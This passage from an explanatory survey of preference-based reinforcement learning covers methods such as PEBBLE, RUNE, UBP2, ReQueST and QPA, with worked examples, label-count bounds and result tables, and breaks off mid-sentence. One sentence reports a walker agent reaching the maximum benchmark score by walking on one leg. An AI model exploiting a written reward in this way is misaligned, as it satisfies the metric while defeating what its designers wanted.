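The encoder also doesn't have to stay fixed. In the methods of Verma and colleagues and of Hejna and Sadigh, labels adjust the whole network, so it can recover a distinction that matters to the teacher even if the unlabelled data gave no reason to make it. But the labels then have to adjust more weights, which loses some of the benefit of learning in fewer dimensions.

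Bobu and colleagues go further and let the robot look for features missing from its description. When its existing features can't explain a person's correction, the robot asks for traces of a new one. This works only if the robot does something in front of the person that reveals the missing feature, and the person notices the problem and corrects it.

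## Does exploring before asking make the first queries more useful?

An agent that explores before asking for feedback can show the teacher a wider range of behaviour. Even a short exploration phase, which uses no labels, has improved results on some simulated robots, although the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from better queries. Under strong assumptions, enough exploration provably makes the number of labels needed independent of the number of states.

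### A reward for unfamiliar states

PEBBLE begins with such a phase. The agent has no task reward yet, so Lee and colleagues give it an intrinsic reward for reaching states unlike the ones already in its memory:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\|s_t-s_t^{(k)}\|.$$

Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state to the current state $s_t$.

Suppose the state is a single number, the height of a robot's torso in metres, and $k=2$. The robot has been lying on the floor, and its memory holds the heights 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. At a height of 0.13, the second-nearest stored state is 0.02 away, so the reward is $\ln 0.02$, about −3.9. If the robot raises its torso to 0.60, the second-nearest state is 0.45 away and the reward is about −0.8. Once the memory also contains 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61, the reward for returning to 0.59 is only about −4.6, so the robot has to keep finding new heights to keep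 its reward high.

The formula comes from an estimator of entropy, which measures how evenly the agent's visits spread over the state space. Large gaps between neighbouring states mean the agent has rarely visited that part of the space. The program also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps its scale steady as the memory fills up.

Exploration lasts 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, and Lee and colleagues count these steps in all their learning curves. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the intrinsic reward, so the agent can learn sustained movements that random actions would rarely produce. The segments should then differ more, which makes each label more informative.

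Only a small part of the feedback budget goes to queries made straight after exploration. With 1,400 labels, the program made 140 queries every 20,000 steps on the two-legged walker and the half-cheetah, and 70 on the four-legged robot, so the first batch was 10% of the total for the first two and 5% for the third. Later batches increasingly show behaviour shaped by the learned reward, so exploration affects them mainly by giving the reward model a better start.

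### Giving old experience new rewards

After exploration, the memory holds thousands of steps with novelty rewards unrelated to the task. PEBBLE replaces every stored reward with the updated reward model's output after each batch of labels.

Relabelling matters because PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which trains a network called the critic to predict long-term reward. For each stored step, the critic learns to predict the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If an early reward model gave a fall a reward of 0.9 and a later one, corrected by the teacher's feedback, gave it 0.1, the critic would keep learning from the 0.9 without relabelling.

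Relabelling also turns the exploration steps, which first supply clips for the teacher, into training data for the policy. Algorithms like those of 2017 learn only from fresh experience, so they can't reuse these steps.

### How much did exploration contribute?

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own version of the 2017 method, which used PPO, a newer learning algorithm. They ran both on the half-cheetah, the walker and the four-legged robot, ten times each, with a scripted teacher. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, and with 1,400 it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. With 1,400 or 2,100 labels, the older method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward.

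That comparison can't isolate the effect of exploration, because PEBBLE also relabels and reuses old experience and chooses queries with answers that are hard for it to predict. An ablation on the four-legged robot, again with 1,400 labels, comes closer to isolating it. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and adding the exploration phase as well made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final return.

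They also added exploration to the PPO method, which improved its results on the four-legged robot and the walker, but they report no such gain on the half-cheetah. PPO cannot reuse the exploration steps, so extra training data doesn't explain the improvement. But the policy also started with the movements it had learned while exploring, which could help even if the labels were no better. A cleaner test would be to show the teacher the exploration clips and then train a new policy from random weights. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to a better-shaped reward, but they didn't run this test.

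On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE matched the agent trained on the true reward, but the label budgets were much larger. Four tasks used between 2,500 and 10,000 labels, while opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole used 25,000 or 50,000. At three to five seconds per label, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to provide 50,000 labels, so exploration alone doesn't make these tasks quick to teach.

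In the trials with human trainers, the authors did the training themselves, watching one-second clips and spending at most an hour on each behaviour. With 50 queries they taught a cart to swing a pole, and with 200 they taught the four-legged robot to wave whichever front leg they chose. In another trial, 200 queries taught the walker to use both legs, whereas an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score by walking on one. These trials show that the method can teach goals that have no written reward function. None of them left out the exploration for comparison, so they can't show whether exploring first made the queries easier to answer.

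### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE stops rewarding novelty when the first labels arrive. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, continue exploration during reward learning and direct it towards behaviour that the labels have not yet settled. Their method, RUNE, starts with PEBBLE's exploration phase and then trains the agent on

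$$r_t=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

The first term is the average prediction of three reward models, and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. If the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for some action, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.3. With the starting weight of $\beta_0=0.05$, the bonus is 0.015. A bonus this small mainly affects choices between actions that look about equally good. Depending on the task, the weight halved about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 training steps.

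The table gives the final success rates on Meta-World, averaged over five runs with a scripted teacher that never erred.

| Task | Full budget | PEBBLE, full budget | RUNE, full budget | RUNE, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Sweep into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% | 80% |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
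| Close a door | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94% | 100% | 99% |

On every task, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. However, PEBBLE lost at most 20 percentage points when Liang and colleagues halved its label budget, so some of the full budgets were larger than necessary. The averages also depend on very few runs. PEBBLE's 80% on the sweeping task has a standard deviation of 40 points, which four successful runs and one complete failure would produce.

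Liang and colleagues also tried three bonuses that ignore human feedback: the nearest-neighbour reward used throughout training, the error of a model that predicts the next state, and the disagreement among several such models. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE was faster still. The researchers tuned each bonus and reported its best results. With a real teacher there would be no known reward to tune against, so the gains would probably be smaller.

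RUNE's reward model was also closer to the true reward, on a measure that ignores differences that can't affect which policy is best. But the comparison used states from a random policy, so it doesn't show that the model was more accurate for skilled behaviour.

### Planning with three kinds of uncertainty

RUNE's agent finds uncertain states by trial and error. If the agent can predict the effects of its actions, it can plan a route to such states instead. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, give it three ensembles, which predict rewards, the next state and long-term value. Their algorithm has no separate exploration phase. The agent imagines many action sequences of $H$ steps and gives each the score

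$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r+\lambda_r\sigma^r+\lambda_d\sigma^d\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu^q+\lambda_q\sigma^q\big).$$

The terms $\mu^r$ and $\sigma^r$ are the predicted reward and its uncertainty, and $\sigma^d$ is the uncertainty about the next state. The terms $\mu^q$ and $\sigma^q$ are the predicted value after the last imagined step and the uncertainty about that value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, and the program adjusts the three weights $\lambda$ during training. If one plan has a predicted return of 5.0 and total bonuses of 0.2, and another has 4.6 and 1.0, the agent follows the second.

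At each step, the planner draws 512 action sequences, keeps the best 64, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this six times. The agent carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. Once the label budget is used up, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, using a scripted teacher and budgets of 500 to 10,000 labels. The table gives success rates averaged over a million training steps, so they depend on how early a method learns as well as how well it learns. MRN adjusts its reward model according to the critic's performance.

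| Task | UBP2 | Same planner, no uncertainty | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Hammer a nail | 29.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Sweep into a hole | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Press a coffee button | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Average of all ten | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

UBP2 lost on only one task, the coffee button, where both RUNE and MRN did better. It was level with RUNE on the sweeping task. Without uncertainty, the planner averaged about the same as the two methods that don't plan, so planning alone explains little of the gain.

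Part of the gain came from the choice of queries. For each candidate pair, the program adds the mean and the standard deviation of the ensemble's predicted probabilities that the teacher will prefer the first segment. A pair scores 0.5 if every model predicts 50%, and about 1 if every model predicts close to 100%. The program favours pairs with high scores, which avoids near-ties but also selects some queries whose answers the models already predict. When the researchers removed this rule but kept the planning bonuses, the average success rate fell to 69.3%.

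The ablations also cast doubt on RUNE's idea of exploring where reward predictions disagree. UBP2 still averaged 75.5 without its bonus for uncertain rewards, but 69.8 without its bonus for uncertain dynamics. Uncertainty about the effects of actions may therefore guide exploration better than disagreement about the reward, at least for a planner. Each variant had only five runs, and results on single tasks varied widely.

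UBP2 did less well with camera images of two simulated robots, which the researchers passed through an existing image encoder. On the walker, UBP2 and the planner without uncertainty did equally well and beat the methods that don't plan. On the half-cheetah, a method without planning did best, although UBP2 still beat the planner without uncertainty.

Nabail and colleagues also prove a regret bound, but it assumes that the reward model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and doesn't account for errors from learning through comparisons. With the Matérn family of kernels, the bound guarantees that average regret approaches zero only if the smoothness $\nu$ exceeds the number of state and action dimensions. For the common choice $\nu=2.5$, the guarantee covers at most two dimensions, far fewer than any of these robots have.

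### The theoretical case for exploring first

Exploration should let an algorithm replace some of its human labels with environment steps. Two theorems describe when this works. In both, the agent explores without any reward, and people then judge a selection of what it found.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, assume that the true reward of each state-action pair is either 0 or 1. The teacher labels individual pairs "good" or "bad", and the probability that a label is right exceeds one half by more than a margin $\Delta$. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of about 0.3.

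After exploration, the program considers all the ways of answering that fit the pairs it has selected so far. It then selects the pair on which two of these possibilities differ most. The largest difference can only shrink as the selection grows. After $N$ selections it is at most of order $D/\sqrt N$, where $D$ measures the complexity of the possible response functions and is roughly the number of features in a linear model. Once the difference is below the margin, the fitted model gives every explored pair the right reward. For episodes of $H$ steps, the number of labels is at most of order

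$$\frac{H D^2}{\Delta^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten features and a margin of 0.3, this is about 1,100 labels for each time step of the episode, ignoring constants. The factor $H$ appears because the theorem allows a different reward at every time step. A robot's reward usually stays the same, so one set of labels could serve all of them.

The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment's dynamics. It also doesn't depend on how close to optimal the final policy has to be, because a reward of 0 or 1 can be exactly right. The method selects queries without using the teacher's answers, so a person could label them all in one sitting. In a small simulation by Kong and Yang, a learner using selected queries needed about 70 labels to reach a given accuracy, compared with 200 for a passive learner. This supports the selection rule but provides little evidence about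 exploration.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study comparisons between whole trajectories. They assume Bradley-Terry answers and a reward that is linear in $d$ known features. The agent first learns a model of the environment. The program then looks for two policies whose expected features differ in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly covered. With $\Delta$ now standing for the difference in features, it maximises

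$$\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ over the earlier pairs, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Suppose 100 earlier pairs differed by 1 in speed and by 0.1 in torso height, with no correlation between the two. Another pair that differs by 1 in speed scores about 0.1, while a pair that differs by only 0.5 in height scores about 0.5. The program chooses the second, which corrects the shortage of information that random behaviour leaves in such directions.

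To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, the number of labels and the number of trajectory pairs are at most of order

$$N_{\text{labels}}\sim\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{pairs}}\sim\frac{|S|^2|A|\,d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. An earlier algorithm that asks for labels while it explores needs one label for every pair, so its bound for labels also contains $|S|^2$. Exploring first removes the number of states from the label count and leaves it in the number of steps. This is a good exchange where steps are cheap, as they are in a simulator.

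The factor $\kappa$ can still make the number of labels very large. It is the reciprocal of the logistic function's smallest slope over the possible differences in reward. If the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most 1, $\kappa$ is about 5. If they can differ by up to 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, which multiplies the label bound by nearly 900. The full bound also grows with the fifth power of the episode length, which the simplified formula leaves out. Zhan and colleagues can reduce $\kappa$ by having people compare single actions, but people then have to judge how well each action would turn out if the agent acted perfectly afterwards.

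Asking every query at the beginning worked badly in the 2017 experiments, but both theorems allow it because the agent first explores everything relevant. PEBBLE's ten episodes of exploration cover far less, which is one reason it needs further queries later. The theorem for linear rewards also leaves part of the dimensionality problem unsolved because it assumes the right features are given.

### Does novelty still mean anything in high dimensions?

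PEBBLE's intrinsic reward depends on distances between states, which become nearly equal in high dimensions. Suppose a state has 100 independent coordinates between 0 and 1, and only one of them, the torso height, matters. The other 99 contribute about 16.5 to the squared distance between two random states, with a standard deviation of about 2. If all stored states have height 0 and the robot rises to height 1, the squared distance grows by only 1. Chance variation in the irrelevant coordinates can easily hide that increase. Some signal remains, because the distance to the $k$-th nearest of many states varies less than the distance to a single random state. But dividing the reward by its standard deviation amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

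Exploring for 10,000 steps also can't cover a state space as large as the half-cheetah's, which has 17 variables. Such a short phase can at most add some variety.

Still, exploration helped PEBBLE on the four-legged robot, the most complex of its three locomotion tasks. Because a robot's joints move together, the objection is less serious for joint angles and speeds than for camera images or states with many irrelevant variables. None of these experiments varied the number of dimensions while keeping the task fixed, so it is unknown at what number the nearest-neighbour reward stops being useful.

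To avoid comparing raw states, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) measures novelty by the distances between compact, learned encodings of state changes. The encoding initially comes from an untrained agent's behaviour, so it may miss distinctions that matter only later.

### Exploring the wrong things

An agent can reach thousands of new states that have nothing to do with the task. A four-legged robot has many more ways of lying on its back than of walking, and a reward for novelty does not distinguish between them. Exploration can therefore waste labels on irrelevant behaviour. When Hussonnois and colleagues sampled clips at random from agents that were learning diverse skills, only 15% of the clips for the four-legged robot, and 2% for a one-legged hopper, showed relevant behaviour. If the two clips in each comparison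 are drawn independently, about 96% of the hopper comparisons contain no relevant clip.

Their remedy is to ask people what is relevant while the agent is still exploring.

1. The agent learns a range of skills, as in *S-EPOA*, with one reward for reaching new states and another for making the skills distinguishable.
2. A person watches single clips and either marks each one as irrelevant or names the behaviour, such as running or a backflip.
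3. A neural network learns to predict these categories. It adds up a score for each category over the steps of a clip and turns the totals into probabilities, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does for two segments.
4. The program assigns each skill to one relevant category and rewards it for behaviour that the network places there. Without this assignment, all the skills might settle on the easiest category. The weight of this reward rises from zero as labels come in.
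5. For later queries, the program uses the network's predictions to draw clips evenly from the relevant categories.

With this selection, more than half of the labelled clips were relevant for each of the four simulated robots, and 79% were relevant for the walker. Skills trained with 1,400 simulated labels usually gave a better start on new tasks than skills learned without human guidance. Their advantage over skills from a preference-guided method was less certain before fine-tuning. In a flat world where the agent had to learn to reach different sectors, the new method covered up to 16 sectors, while the preference-guided method covered them much less well once there were four or more.

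In a small experiment with human labels, the authors themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes on the flat world with four categories. The results were close to those with simulated labels. Each clip was a single picture of the agent's path, which is easier to judge than a video of a moving robot.

These results do not show that guided exploration reduces the number of labels needed to train a reward model. The researchers used the test tasks themselves as the relevant categories, and the agents then learned those tasks from the true reward. The method also assumes that people can list the relevant behaviours in advance. If a person wants a robot to walk in a particular way, they still have to compare different gaits after labelling clips as "walking".

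### When exploration can do damage

A fall does no damage in a simulator, but a physical robot looking for unusual states may hit a wall, drop what it is carrying or bend its own joints, because these events are novel. Hussonnois and colleagues give unsafe behaviour as one reason for human guidance, but in their method the agent explores without guidance until the first labels arrive. A person can mark a clip as irrelevant only after the robot has done what the clip shows.

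Nabail and colleagues also tested avoiding uncertain states. At test time, they reversed the sign of the uncertainty bonuses so that the planner avoided what it couldn't predict. Success in opening a drawer fell from 77.7 to 30.8, and success in sweeping an object into a hole fell from 36.4 to 6.4. They suspect that their uncertainty estimates are useful for finding new information but don't measure danger well. The experiment didn't count accidents, so it doesn't show whether the robot became any safer.

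Safety limits that a designer sets in advance can rule out known dangers, but they also keep the robot from showing the teacher any behaviour outside those limits. Synthesised queries avoid this conflict because a program can show the teacher behaviour that no robot has carried out.

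## How much can be gained by choosing or synthesising the queries?

An agent's memory usually holds far more pairs of clips than a teacher could compare, so a program has to choose among them. The common rules pick pairs whose answers the reward model can't predict well, but in experiments they often do little better than picking at random. Rules based on how the answers would change the agent's behaviour have brought larger gains. A program can also synthesise clips of behaviour that the agent has never shown, although the evidence for this comes from simple simulations.

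### Four rules and four candidate pairs

Suppose a program has fitted four reward models to the first few labels on a walking robot, and each is equally likely to be right. Models 1 and 2 give a staggering walk a total reward of 3 and a hop 1, while models 3 and 4 reverse these. Models 1 and 3 give −1 for rolling over to the left and −5 for rolling to the right, while models 2 and 4 reverse these. All four subtract 3 if a stagger ends in a fall. All four also give rewards close to zero to two clips of the robot twitching on the floor. The first clip's reward is 0.1 higher under models 1 and 2, and the second's is 0.1 higher under models 3 and 4.

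The program can ask one question. Four rules could choose it:

- Uniform sampling picks any pair with equal probability.
- The entropy rule takes one model's probability $P$ that the teacher will prefer the first clip. It picks the pair with the highest $-P\log_2P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$, which peaks at 1 bit when $P$ is 50%.
- The disagreement rule picks the pair on which $P$ varies most between models, here measured by its standard deviation.
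- The expected value of information is the average improvement in the agent's behaviour that an answer would bring:

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb E_y\Big[\max_b\,\mathbb E[R(b)\mid y]\Big]-\max_b\,\mathbb E[R(b)].$$

Here $y$ is the teacher's answer, $b$ is a behaviour the robot could adopt, and $R(b)$ is its total reward. The table shows the rules applied to the four pairs. The entropy is the same whichever model the program uses.

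| Candidate pair | Models' predictions for the first clip | Entropy | Disagreement | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar twitches | 52.5%, 52.5%, 47.5%, 47.5% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Stagger or hop | 88%, 88%, 12%, 12% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Roll left or roll right | 98%, 2%, 98%, 2% | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Stagger, or stagger ending in a fall | 95% from all four | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

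Before the question, the stagger and the hop each have an expected reward of 2. If the teacher prefers the stagger, the combined probability of the models that favour it rises to 88%, and its expected reward becomes $0.88\times3+0.12\times1=2.76$, a gain of 0.76. The gain is the same if the teacher prefers the hop.

The entropy rule picks the twitches, where the answer is hard to predict only because the clips are almost the same. The disagreement rule picks the rolls. An answer there would resolve a real disagreement between the models, but it wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, because the robot shouldn't roll over in either direction. Uniform sampling gains 0.20 on average, more than either rule. Real candidates rarely separate the rules this clearly, but the example shows how a rule can target uncertainty and still do worse than choosing queries at random.

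The disagreement rule avoids the twitches here because each model gives similar clips similar rewards. If the models' errors on two similar clips were unrelated, the rule could also favour near-ties, as Mu and colleagues argued when they proposed S-EPOA.

The value of information is the right quantity to maximise, but it can rarely be computed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) calls it intractable for continuous, high-dimensional states because it depends on what the best policy would do under each updated reward model. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, a direct calculation would require refitting the reward model and retraining the policy 2,000 times to choose a single query.

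### Testing the rules on a four-legged robot

In their benchmark B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested the less computationally demanding rules by adding each one to PEBBLE. Each rule had ten runs, in which a four-legged robot had to learn to walk with 1,000 or 2,000 queries. Entropy and disagreement did better than uniform sampling. A coverage rule, which spreads the queries as widely as possible over the stored behaviour, did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

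The coverage rule may itself suffer from the dimensionality problem. It joins all the states of each pair of clips into one vector and measures distances between these vectors. With dozens of state variables and 50 steps per clip, each vector has thousands of entries, and distances in so many dimensions tend to be nearly equal.

When the scripted teacher could declare two clips equally good, it did so more often for pairs chosen by entropy or disagreement, yet the agents trained using those pairs still earned more reward. This seems to contradict the worry about near-ties, but a tie can be informative. If two models confidently disagree about whether a stagger or a hop is better, a tie corrects both. A tie between two twitches adds little because every model already predicts it.

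Lee and colleagues tested the selection rules on this one task, so their benchmark doesn't show whether the ranking holds for other robots. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 results suggest that it doesn't, because choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some of their tasks.

The scripted teachers also make early queries look easier than they are. The teachers that skip queries or declare ties use a threshold that depends on how well the agent is doing:

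$$\delta=0.1\,\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $H$ is the length of a clip, $T$ the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the agent's average return. For 50-step clips from 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 4 when the agent averages a return of 800 but only 0.2 when it averages 40. The teacher therefore makes finer distinctions when the agent is hardly moving, which is when a person would probably struggle most.

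The short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the total weight. If a robot stumbles but recovers at the end of a clip, this teacher can give the stumble little weight. No choice of queries fully corrects this bias, because it affects the answers about every pair of clips.

Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of PEBBLE's queries. They kept the total number fixed and tested one schedule that doubled the first batch, with fewer queries later, and another that halved it, with more later. Neither did much better than equal batches on most tasks. Timing could matter more for an agent that starts with random behaviour and learns from a human teacher, because PEBBLE explores before the first batch and the teacher in this test made no mistakes.

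### When the useful clip doesn't exist

All of these rules select from what the agent has already done. A good rule can find clips of the robot taking a step among 10,000 candidates even if only one in a thousand shows it, but if none do, the only clips available are of the robot on the floor.

Reddy and colleagues avoid this limit by synthesising the clips. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows.

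1. The agent first collects experience without a teacher, in most cases by acting randomly. A program uses this to train a generative model, which produces plausible starting states and predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. The program searches for a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that makes a useful query. It maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures usefulness, $p$ is the probability of the sequence under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequence has to be.
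3. The teacher watches the result and labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Four neural networks learn to predict these categories, and the program repeats the search with the updated networks.
5. Once the teacher is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts work. It plans its actions with the same model of the environment.

A step's reward is the average of fixed category values, weighted by the networks' predicted probabilities. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set these values to 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A step that is 70% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe therefore has a reward of −0.3, and the agent avoids it.

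In each round, the program makes one query for each of four objectives. The first maximises the disagreement among the networks. The second maximises predicted reward, so that the teacher can catch behaviour that the networks wrongly rate highly. The third minimises predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that an agent would seldom produce. The fourth maximises the distance from what the teacher has already labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to their errors.

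The navigation task shows why the second objective is useful. The first labels came from a few imperfect demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right towards its goal. From these, the reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in the same direction. The program therefore proposed positions in the top right corner, and the simulated teacher labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could act on it.

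### Does synthesis beat real behaviour?

In the navigation task, the agent trained near the goal in one corner of a square, then started the test from the opposite corner, with a trap in the way. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that queried real trajectories, one from a random policy and one from a policy that maximised the learned reward. Neither method discovered the trap in training. In the test, their agents never reached the goal and entered the trap about 75% of the time, while ReQueST's agents learned to avoid it completely. A chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, shows a success rate of roughly 60% to 80% for ReQueST, so some of its agents avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

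The researchers designed the task to favour synthesis. Each query was a single move to any position in the square, and they programmed the dynamics by hand instead of learning them. This setup also let ReQueST learn about the trap without visiting it. When the researchers tested the reward models from the original starting corner, the methods using real trajectories did as well as ReQueST or better.

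An experiment with handwritten digits had a similar design. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the researchers trained the generative model on all ten. ReQueST could therefore generate queries with digits that were absent from the other methods' training data.

The Car Racing game is a harder test because the states are images and the starting conditions are the same in training and testing. The program compressed each image from 12,288 values to 32 and learned to predict the next image. ReQueST scored nearly 1,700 on Leike and Reddy's chart, while both methods using real trajectories stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the lack of variety in the real trajectories, which rarely showed the car off the road. Removing the objective that minimises reward hurt performance most, which supports their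 explanation.

However, the gain in Car Racing may come from choosing queries well rather than from synthesising them. ReQueST also beat a version that drove randomly inside the learned model, so the objectives mattered. But the experiments didn't apply the same four objectives to the stored random driving, so they don't show whether synthesis itself helped. All the results are averages over three runs with simulated teachers. Each label covers a single step, so the label counts are not comparable with PEBBLE's.

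### What a dynamics model learns from random behaviour

ReQueST does not need skilled behaviour from the agent at the time of the query, but it does need a dynamics model. If that model is trained only on a robot flailing on the floor, its data contains no examples of what happens when the robot pushes off with one foot while standing, so its prediction of a walk is a guess. Random early behaviour is then a problem for the dynamics model, and fixing it requires environment steps instead of labels.

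Errors also build up along a synthesised clip. If an error grew by 5% with each predicted step, it would be about 11 times as large after 50 steps, the length of a Car Racing query. The search may even favour sequences with such errors, because the dynamics model's mistakes can raise a sequence's score on one of the four objectives. The teacher would then spend time judging something the robot cannot do.

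Reddy and colleagues had a related problem in Car Racing, where a search that could choose every state freely produced clips that people couldn't understand, even with a high $\lambda$. They therefore started each clip from a real image and let the search choose only the actions, with the dynamics model predicting the states that followed. This worked best in Car Racing, whereas the navigation task needed $\lambda=0$, which ignores realism. So in the more realistic of the two tasks, the synthesised queries had to stay close to existing experience, even though they were meant to go beyond it.

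Reddy and colleagues note that one dynamics model can serve many tasks, which spreads the harm from any accidents during random exploration across those tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random data. They also suggest retraining the model as the agent improves, but didn't test this. In a walking task, retraining would let the synthesised clips show more skilled walking as the robot improves.

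### Labels on behaviour the agent has left behind

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make almost the opposite criticism of common rules for selecting queries. They argue that too many labels go to old or unusual clips, which may improve the reward model overall without helping the agent with its current behaviour.

The first demonstration used a flat square where an agent had to move from one corner to the other. PEBBLE received only eight labels on clips of five steps each. Uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling both tended to pick clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips instead produced a better policy with the same number of labels.

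A short bound explains why this can work. Suppose the reward model's average error on the states and actions of the current policy is at most $\epsilon$, and the critic's estimate of long-term reward adds an average error of at most $\alpha$. The total error in the policy's estimated value is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can produce a value error of 1. Errors on states that the policy never visits don't enter the bound. But the bound covers only how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. To find a better one, the agent also has to judge actions that it doesn't yet take.

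On most tasks, the remedy, QPA, draws its queries at random from the last ten trajectories rather than the standard 100. It also takes half the experience used to train the policy from recent trajectories, and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. Unlike PEBBLE and SURF, QPA needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement between reward models.

The table gives average final returns over five runs with a scripted teacher that never errs.

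| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Half-cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Half-cheetah, running | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
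| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

On the walker and the half-cheetah, QPA with 60 labels did better than PEBBLE with more than twice as many labels. Its lead over SURF was often smaller than the variation between runs. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA had the highest average success rate, but the standard deviations were around 40 percentage points, so those results are weak evidence that it is better.

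The humanoid has 67 state variables and 21 motors, more than any other robot in the table, and 5,000 labels were not enough for any method. This is consistent with more dimensions requiring more labels, but comparing different robots can't separate this effect from the effect of poor random behaviour.

When Hu and colleagues changed PEBBLE only by choosing recent clips for its queries, the agents improved considerably on three walker and half-cheetah tasks. In a broader ablation, this change helped overall, but QPA's full advantage depended on combining it with the use of recent experience in policy training. The extra pairs cut from each labelled pair usually helped as well. The gains in the table are therefore larger than those from choosing recent queries alone.

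Hu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to draw some queries from a wider range of experience. Drawing 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole memory reduced performance on the locomotion tasks. A random draw from old experience finds a high-reward clip only by luck, so most of these labels went to behaviour that the agent had already abandoned.

The results of QPA and ReQueST are largely compatible, although they seem to support opposite advice. QPA's agents worked in the environment they trained in, where accurate rewards for current behaviour matter most. ReQueST's clearest advantage appeared when the agent faced states it had not met in training. Recent clips therefore suit a reward model that serves only the current agent, but a model that has to work elsewhere, as in McKinney and colleagues' retraining tests, needs labels on a wider range of clips.

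Choosing recent clips does not help while the agent still acts at random. Hu and colleagues kept PEBBLE's exploration phase and made the first query after 9,000 steps.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A program can also save labels by skipping some queries. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* gives a rule for doing this, with a mathematical guarantee. In each round the agent runs two policies, and the program decides whether their trajectories are worth a query.

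The rule assumes a reward that is linear in known features. After fitting the weights $\hat\theta$, the program treats the true weights as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$. Its covariance is $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ and the feature difference $\Delta$ are as in Zhan and colleagues' selection rule. The program draws two sets of weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and calculates how much they disagree about a new pair on average:

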